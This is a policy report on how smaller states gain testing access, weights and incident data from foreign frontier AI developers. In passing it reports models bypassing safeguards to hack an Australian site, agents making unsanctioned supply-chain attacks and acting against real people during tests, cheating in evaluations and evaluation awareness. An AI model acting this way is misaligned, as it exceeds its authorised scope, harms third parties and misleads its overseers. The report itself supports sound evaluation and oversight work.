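# How smaller states secure access to frontier AI models and incident data from foreign developers

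## Who builds frontier models and who wants to test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. The few companies that train frontier models are nearly all in the United States and China, but people use the models almost everywhere. Governments elsewhere therefore have to judge the dangers of products made by foreign companies that they mostly cannot command. Since 2023, a growing number of these governments have set up public bodies to test the models. These bodies need the cooperation of foreign companies and often of foreign governments.

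### Frontier models and their developers

General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the most capable subset of them. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators have used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of that, so a model can fall into the EU's stricter tier without being a frontier model in California. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. By June 2025, *Data on AI Models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and hardware, listed more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

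The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and controls its release. The home state is the state whose law governs the developer, in practice the United States or China.

Universities now play almost no part in building frontier models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, attributes 87 of the 95 "notable" models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone. The full chapter counts 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The chapter's web page lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because the underlying database keeps growing. "Notable" is a much looser test than "frontier" (a high citation rate can be enough), so if anything these counts overstate how widely frontier development is spread.

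Computing power explains much of the concentration. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked specialised chips on which companies train large models. China held 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Epoch AI also estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The commentator Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models. Computing power can't be the only cause, since Chinese companies have held second place with a small fraction of the American supply, but no third country has come close with less computing power than China.

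How companies release their models adds to their control. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. The next most common route was to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, without restrictions on use. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

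### Why the risks cross borders

A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product other firms build on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but someone may use it to produce them in any country where it is available. The same is true of help with biological or chemical weapons and of the ability to break into computer systems.

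The clearest cases so far involve computer intrusion. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Australia was exposed to a foreign company's model before it went on sale, so a check at the point of sale could not have helped. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language.

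British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that a cyberattack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools" (Associated Press, 2026). The authorities had not yet identified the attacker, so any link to a particular foreign developer remains unconfirmed.

### The national institutes

A national institute, usually called an AI safety or security institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom set up the first, the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute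 established* (2025). The institute, usually abbreviated to UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation. Its staff test leading models before and after release. They assess how far a model can assist a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold against misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. They then brief ministers and allied governments. CEPA points out that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Schwab and colleagues likewise found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings.

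The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, was founded in November 2023 under an executive order of President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

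The body's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", while keeping the old legal definition, according to the Space.com article *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The body's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The body did nearly all of its 2026 work as CAISI, which remains the more familiar abbreviation.

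CAISI's duties only partly overlap with UK AISI's. On its official page, NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of "adversary" systems, which in practice means Chinese ones. The last item is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI the same task under its previous name. A foreign institute that turns to CAISI as a fellow tester is also dealing with an office whose job includes resisting foreign rules.

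The British body has far more money than the American one. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. The AI Security Institute gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year. That is roughly $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which equates £120 million with $161 million, so the American budget is closer to one-ninth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a ratio of almost six to one because it adds $5 million to the American budget, one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund.

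The gap is likely to widen. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise it to $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. In October 2026, the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, AFP reported. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

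Staff numbers partly track budgets. DSIT (2026) counts more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI in its annual report, and Transformer puts the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. The two look closer in output. DSIT says that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while NIST claims more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, some of them on unreleased models, in its May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Models and evaluations are different units, so these figures can't be used to rank the two bodies, but they suggest that CAISI has had access to the models despite its small budget.

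By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Other governments have followed Britain and the United States. An international network of institutes began in 2024, and CEPA lists its founding members as those two countries, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes of their own.

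### Which states count as smaller

In this report, a smaller state is any state, whatever its population or wealth, that wants to test models from a developer based in another country. Schwab and colleagues use a similar term, "AI middle-power", for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others use the models. Such a state, they write, must govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax". They did not define the term by wealth because a list of rich economies would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

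"Smaller state" describes a relation between one state and one developer, so even the United States is a smaller state in relation to a Chinese company. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and didn't need permission because Z.ai had published the weights. If Z.ai had kept them private, CAISI would have had to ask for any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

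The United Kingdom is the hardest case for this definition. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London, but its American parent, Google, has the final say over releases, so the UK does not count as a home state. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google, and Schwab and colleagues, who classify developers by headquarters, put the UK among the states without a frontier developer. CEPA reports that UK AISI obtained access to DeepMind's models by agreement, just as it did with the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The UK is still unusually well placed for a smaller state because the laboratory is in London. The institute recruited from DeepMind and, in CEPA's view, won the companies' trust partly through such hires. Parliament could presumably also regulate the work done in London, an option most smaller states lack.

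Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless class both countries as having no frontier developer, because by outside estimates neither company had trained a model above California's 10²⁶ threshold as of 30 July 2026. A single large training run could change either country's classification. If Mistral crossed the threshold, France would become a home state only in relation to Mistral, and its position towards OpenAI or Anthropic would not change.

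The EU is the strongest test of whether market size and law are enough to secure access. It has a huge market and a binding law on general-purpose models, but hosts no leading developer. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

### What an institute may want, and whose consent it needs

Evaluation access is one of three things an institute may want from a foreign developer. It means having permission and the technical means to test a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Access can range from typing prompts to inspecting the model's internals, and it is most useful before release, while the developer can still change the model.

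The institute may also want the model weights. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer, so the developer of a closed model has good reason to refuse.

Incident reports describe events in which a model caused, or nearly caused, grave harm. Rules differ on what counts as grave harm. The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but excludes near misses.

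A state that wants to test a frontier model needs the developer's agreement, unless a law compels access or the model is open-weight. Even if the developer agrees, its home state can block access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* describes the restrictions as temporary.

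A state may need a third consent, from another government that already holds the information. The UK and the United States have a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions, on sharing research and model testing. A state outside that arrangement can learn the results only if one of the two publishes them or passes them on. Transformer reports that in June the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. This may not have stopped all publication, since NIST still features the assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. A foreign institute that used to read CAISI's findings on American models online may now have to ask the US government for them.

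## What evaluation access consists of

After a developer agrees to let an institute test a model, the two sides still have to negotiate most of the terms. They must settle how far the testers may look inside the model, whether its safeguards stay on, how long the test lasts and how many attempts it allows. They also have to agree on whether the testers can read the model's reasoning, which technical documents they receive and what they may publish. A developer can be generous on some of these terms and strict on others.

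Poor access terms can cause testers to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). False negatives are the bigger worry because most restrictions on access make a model look less dangerous than it is.

### Depth and safeguards

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or controls, such as log-probabilities (the likelihood the model assigns to each possible next word) or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the testers' own data). White-box access gives testers the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it works, and the gradients, which show how changes to its internal parameters would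 alter its output.

Testers with only black-box access may conclude that a behaviour doesn't exist because none of their prompts produced it. No one can try more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Testers can also miss rare outputs. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, whereas log-probabilities would show directly that the answer is possible.

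Whether safeguards are active is a separate term of access. A developer can provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was not trained to refuse requests, or switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and outputs. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box access because the tester still sees only the model's outputs.

A tester who cannot turn off a model's safeguards may mistake refusal for inability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Someone who tried both public versions could easily have judged Astra less capable of cyberattacks. UK AISI tested both models with safeguards off and found Astra far more capable.

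Results from a model with its safeguards off overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the product, so an institute ideally gets versions with and without safeguards, or a switch to turn the safeguards on and off.

### Time, attempts and compute

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external testers had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that testers with three weeks or less mostly have to reuse existing methods and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Tests this short can catch obvious weaknesses, but readers can easily take the results to mean that the model has no others.

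During a longer test before release, the developer may keep changing the model, so customers may get a different version from the one tested. Testing after release avoids this problem but comes too late to affect the launch.

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much the number of attempts matters. The institute tested the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for attack exercises) with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

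Suppose the model's true success rate is 0.3 and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then 0.7ⁿ, which is 34% for three attempts and 3% for ten. An institute with only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success and wrongly reporting that the model couldn't complete the range.

The true rate may not be 0.3, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, an evaluator making even ten attempts would miss the capability about half the time. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model and the second to finish the range, did so in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At a true rate of 0.2, three attempts would all fail 51% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail 11% of the time.

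Partial scores reduce the problem, because a tester who saw three failures would still know how many steps the model completed. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Each attempt also needs enough computing power, which testers usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. With a lower cap, testers might have concluded that the model had reached the limit of its ability when it had only run out of tokens. UK AISI later found that raising such caps changes how capable models appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance.

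### Reasoning, documents and publication

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can show testers the raw text, a summary or nothing at all. Testers who can't see the reasoning may misread a failure, because the model may lack the skill, may have avoided the task without openly refusing, or may have recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently. The last possibility is called "evaluation awareness". OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical report it published with the model, that evaluation awareness limits what its own alignment tests can show.

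Hidden reasoning can also produce false positives. A tester who sees only a correct final answer may not notice that the model cheated, and may credit it with a skill it never used. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the written steps don't always reflect what produced the answer.

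Charnock and colleagues sort the useful documents into four groups, which cover the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, shows why these documents matter. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, the developer may have forbidden it to in the system prompt, and a tester who hasn't read the prompt could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the answer.

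Documents also let testers check a company's claims. OpenAI once told METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

An institute also needs some freedom to publish its findings. If a developer can veto unwelcome ones, other governments may take silence for a clean result. Where the findings appear matters too. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding points out that independent testers' findings about the model appeared in OpenAI's system card but not in its launch announcement. (Gooding writes for Socket, a security vendor with an interest in the subject.) Full freedom would be hard to defend, though, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard also shows attackers how to do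 it. A reasonable term would let the institute publish its conclusions without the developer's approval and hold back the methods until the developer has fixed the flaw.

### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three Access Levels. They based the levels partly on the EU's code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

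| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and classifiers that testers can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | AL1 plus the methods behind the developer's own tests and the settings of the deployed model | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
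| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to classifiers | AL2 plus full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Testers often don't get even AL1 access. The one-week tests of the Claude Sonnet models would have been too short to qualify. AL2 has partial precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how they work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes this collaboration as voluntary. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, but they relied on public information, so companies may have granted more access in private.

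A developer can offer AL2 on one term and AL1 on another. Better access on one term can partly make up for limits on another. Log-probabilities, for example, let testers reach firm results from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But extra documents help little if a team has only a week to read them, and even complete documentation won't reliably reveal a backdoor that shows up only in the model's internals.

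The labels do not yet have agreed meanings. The main rival account is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It uses the same three levels but defines them differently. It places the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. Its AL3 also includes reading the model weights, which the original AL3 doesn't list. An institute that negotiates for "AL2" should therefore specify each item it wants.

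### What UK AISI found on good terms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had better terms than most testers, and two of its results from late 2026 would have been hard to get without them. The first concerns a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, and the targets here were outside the model's assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

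These figures measure what a model tends to do unasked, which a test of ability alone would not show. Measuring this takes enough runs. If the true rate is 6.3%, a tester with only ten runs would see no such attack 52% of the time, and could wrongly conclude that Sol never does this.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable view from its own tests. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with Sol. OpenAI's and UK AISI's results can both be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in the kind of scenario that UK AISI set up. But a government that had only OpenAI's documents would not have learned about the worse behaviour.

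UK AISI published the second result on 1 December, after testing GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder cyber range called "Zero Energy". The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to the target. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints.

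Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve.

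The time of about five hours in some headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability as well as ability. If the true success rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time.

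UK AISI listed many caveats. The models' safeguards were off. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection but no security team monitoring it or responding. One of Windows' built-in protections was disabled, and the security updates dated from before September. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. The results therefore can't show whether a publicly available model could break into a well-defended company from outside.

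The institute nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. That description fits the models' skill within the test, which better tools, larger budgets or a human helper could improve. It fits less well as a claim about attacks on real companies, because the configuration error and the lack of defenders made the task easier. UK AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

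The test of GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how little time even a favoured institute gets. UK AISI ran it on a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours, but four days are only 96 hours, so the institute must have run several in parallel. It could do this because the range already existed. An institute that started building one when the model arrived would have finished months after the release.

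### Why developers limit access

Developers have three main reasons to limit access, and Charnock and colleagues take all of them seriously. First, a tester who has probed a model's safeguards knows how to defeat them, and that knowledge could leak to attackers. A dishonest tester could also use a safeguards-off model for an attack. Second, access can expose trade secrets. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and testers who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Third, setting up and supervising access takes staff time, often in the busy weeks before a release.

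Hurel and colleagues examine the security risks in more detail. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets eight kinds of access against seven risks, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome, and rates the combinations as high, medium or low. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
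|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. They rate the power to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind and access to prompts and outputs as one of the least dangerous. Fine-tuning, one of the best ways to find a model's upper limits, requires the most dangerous kind. An institute will probably find it easier to negotiate access to visible reasoning and log-probabilities, which are in the low-risk group and already prevent several of the errors described above.

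The ratings are rough, and the study calls them indicative. They draw on published research, known incidents and workshops, and the study consulted 39 experts overall. Google, itself a developer, supported the project. The study covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A developer may worry more about a foreign government's institute than about a private evaluator, since the matrix lists state-sponsored groups among likely attackers.

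Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. A developer can let testers work through an interface while the model stays on its own servers, or invite them to its offices. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, record everything testers do and limit each person to the information they need. Contracts can add confidentiality clauses and deadlines for reporting dangerous discoveries. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison officer and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate every test from scratch. Secure enclaves would let testers examine a model in a protected computing environment without being able to copy it, but they are less mature and still need to become more efficient for very large models.

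Charnock and colleagues think these measures put AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. This seems right for leaks and trade secrets, where the safeguards are familiar. Their paper contains less on accidents during the test itself, such as the one UK AISI had in 2026.

The AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge with classifiers disabled and live internet access, a setup it called "standard in our cyber testing", according to CyberScoop. The institute reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had clear targets inside the test range but no explicit rules for using the open internet.

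SecurityBrief UK reports that UK AISI responded by tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing its test designs so that containment no longer depends on a model's good behaviour. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the Zero Energy runs were offline and that the institute monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test. A developer can now reasonably ask any institute that wants a model with its safeguards off how it would prevent a similar accident.

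### What a small institute could do with deep access

The cost of running the models is a minor obstacle. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and the 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra less than $5,000. The range was a larger obstacle, as it took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI also had a specialist contractor and help from the NCSC. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls UK AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. Even so, UK AISI's review of the range missed the configuration error.

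Secure facilities also take continuing work. The AI Security Institute had its engineering, security and cyber teams search a copy of its research platform for weaknesses, using frontier models. In two weeks they found and fixed several real problems. An institute with a dozen employees would hold the same sensitive material on its computers but could hardly spare three teams for such a search.

A very small institute would probably get little from white-box access, because its staff would need to know how to interpret activations and gradients and would need more time than developers usually give. A model with its safeguards off, visible reasoning and enough attempts would probably be more useful to them. This access falls within AL1, and a competent team can use it with ordinary prompts and existing tests. They would still need an isolated test environment, since the agents in UK AISI's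 accident needed only an internet connection and disabled classifiers to cause harm.

Some of the preparation doesn't require a developer's permission. UK AISI has published its Inspect testing software, parts of its engineering playbook, and a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which helps when attempts are limited. A small institute can practise with these on open-weight models, to which it has full access. A team that has done so can make use of even a one-week test of a closed model. In UK AISI's cyber tests, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

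## What holding the model weights would add

An institute can retrain an open-weight model, study its internals and run it as often as its computers allow. With a closed model, it can do only what the developer permits, because the developer keeps the weights.

### Four ways to reach a model

The institute can hold its own copy of the weights or do white-box testing on the developer's machines. The developer can also run the model in a data centre inside the smaller state while keeping control of it. Otherwise, the institute can use the same API access as any customer.

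| Arrangement | Who can inspect the internals | Who can alter the model | Who can copy it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute holds a copy of the weights | Institute | Institute | Institute | Institute only |
| White-box testing on the developer's machines | Institute, within agreed limits | Institute, if the developer allows fine-tuning | Developer | Developer |
| Developer-controlled inference inside the smaller state | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the smaller state by closing the data centre |
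| Ordinary API access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

In every arrangement except the first, the home state can also end access by giving the developer an order.

Hosting a model locally without access to its weights gives a tester little more than an API does. Sensitive prompts can stay in the country, but testers still see only outputs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, count control over inference among the forms of AI sovereignty that small and middle powers can realistically reach. A state gains that control if it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. If a foreign developer controls the model, the developer can still turn it off even when the servers are in the country.

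Even local hosting is unusual for the leading American models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models typically run on servers in the United States, so foreigners can use the models while the weights stay there.

### What only a copy gives

A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model or read its activations without giving them the weights. Holding a copy would let them do this without the developer watching or being able to stop them.

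Fine-tuning tests show why that could matter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. A government institute could run the same kind of test on a developer's machines, but the developer might then see the training tasks. If those tasks drew on classified knowledge of weapons, the institute probably couldn't run the test there.

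Research on model internals also benefits from open-ended access, because one finding often suggests an experiment that the access agreement does not cover. UK AISI's Model Transparency team does some work that requires weights.

A copy of the weights also makes tests repeatable. A developer can update or retire a hosted model, which may leave an institute unable to check last year's result. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with private hosting that sends no data to the provider.

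Finally, an institute with its own copy of the weights could keep using a model after losing access through the developer. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company disabled them for every user. An institute with the weights could have continued to run them, provided it had the hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model discussed below, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a single chip holds. The copy would also get no updates, so it would be a useful backup for a few months but would then become a poor indication of what frontier models can do.

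### Why developers refuse

Weights are unusually easy to steal in one piece. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A thief who wants a model's abilities needs only the weights and enough information to run them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for protecting weights. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs at best. SL3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders, and SL5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the weights a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes data-centre requirements for the top level and assumes attackers whose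 expertise is years ahead of anything public.

Each new copy needs the same protection as the original, because a thief can choose the easiest target. If a developer protects its weights at SL3 and a foreign institute protects its copy at SL1, the model is only as safe as the institute's copy. Developers have also been reducing the number of places where they keep weights. According to the FAR.AI talk, some researchers still have them on laptops and other personal hardware, but companies are likely to confine them increasingly to data centres. Giving a small institute a copy would add another location, which the institute would have to defend against the same attackers on a much smaller budget.

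A theft would also disable many of the developer's other protections. An earlier risk report by Anthropic lists weight security, real-time classifiers, monitoring and access controls among its measures against the use of its models for chemical or biological weapons. The last three work only while people use the model through systems that Anthropic controls, and someone with the weights could run the model elsewhere. UK AISI similarly notes that once weights are published, the developer can no longer ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. A copy stolen from an institute would be just as hard to recall.

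Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an appendix on weight security. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's reading of the report, finds that cyber risk drove changes throughout it, including in that appendix. The analyst says the immediate cause was UK AISI's July test of Mythos 5, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the test transcripts when it published the report, and it would know even less about what an institute did with a private copy of a model. The accident didn't involve stolen weights, but it gives Anthropic a concrete reason to doubt that even an experienced institute can contain a model.

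There is no public record of any foreign institute receiving the weights of a closed frontier model, so an institute that asks for them today can't cite a public precedent. A confidential transfer is possible. UK AISI says closed models can be accessed only through interfaces the developer controls.

### What export law adds

A developer's home state has its own reason to refuse to let the weights be shared, since it would lose the power to cut off the institute's access. It can use export law to stop a developer that is willing to share them.

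Under US rules, a company can export technology by "releasing" it to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to model weights is probably a release. Remote use of a model probably isn't, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. A release to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. White-box testing at a developer's office in California could therefore raise the same legal problem as sending the weights abroad, at least if foreign testers can read them.

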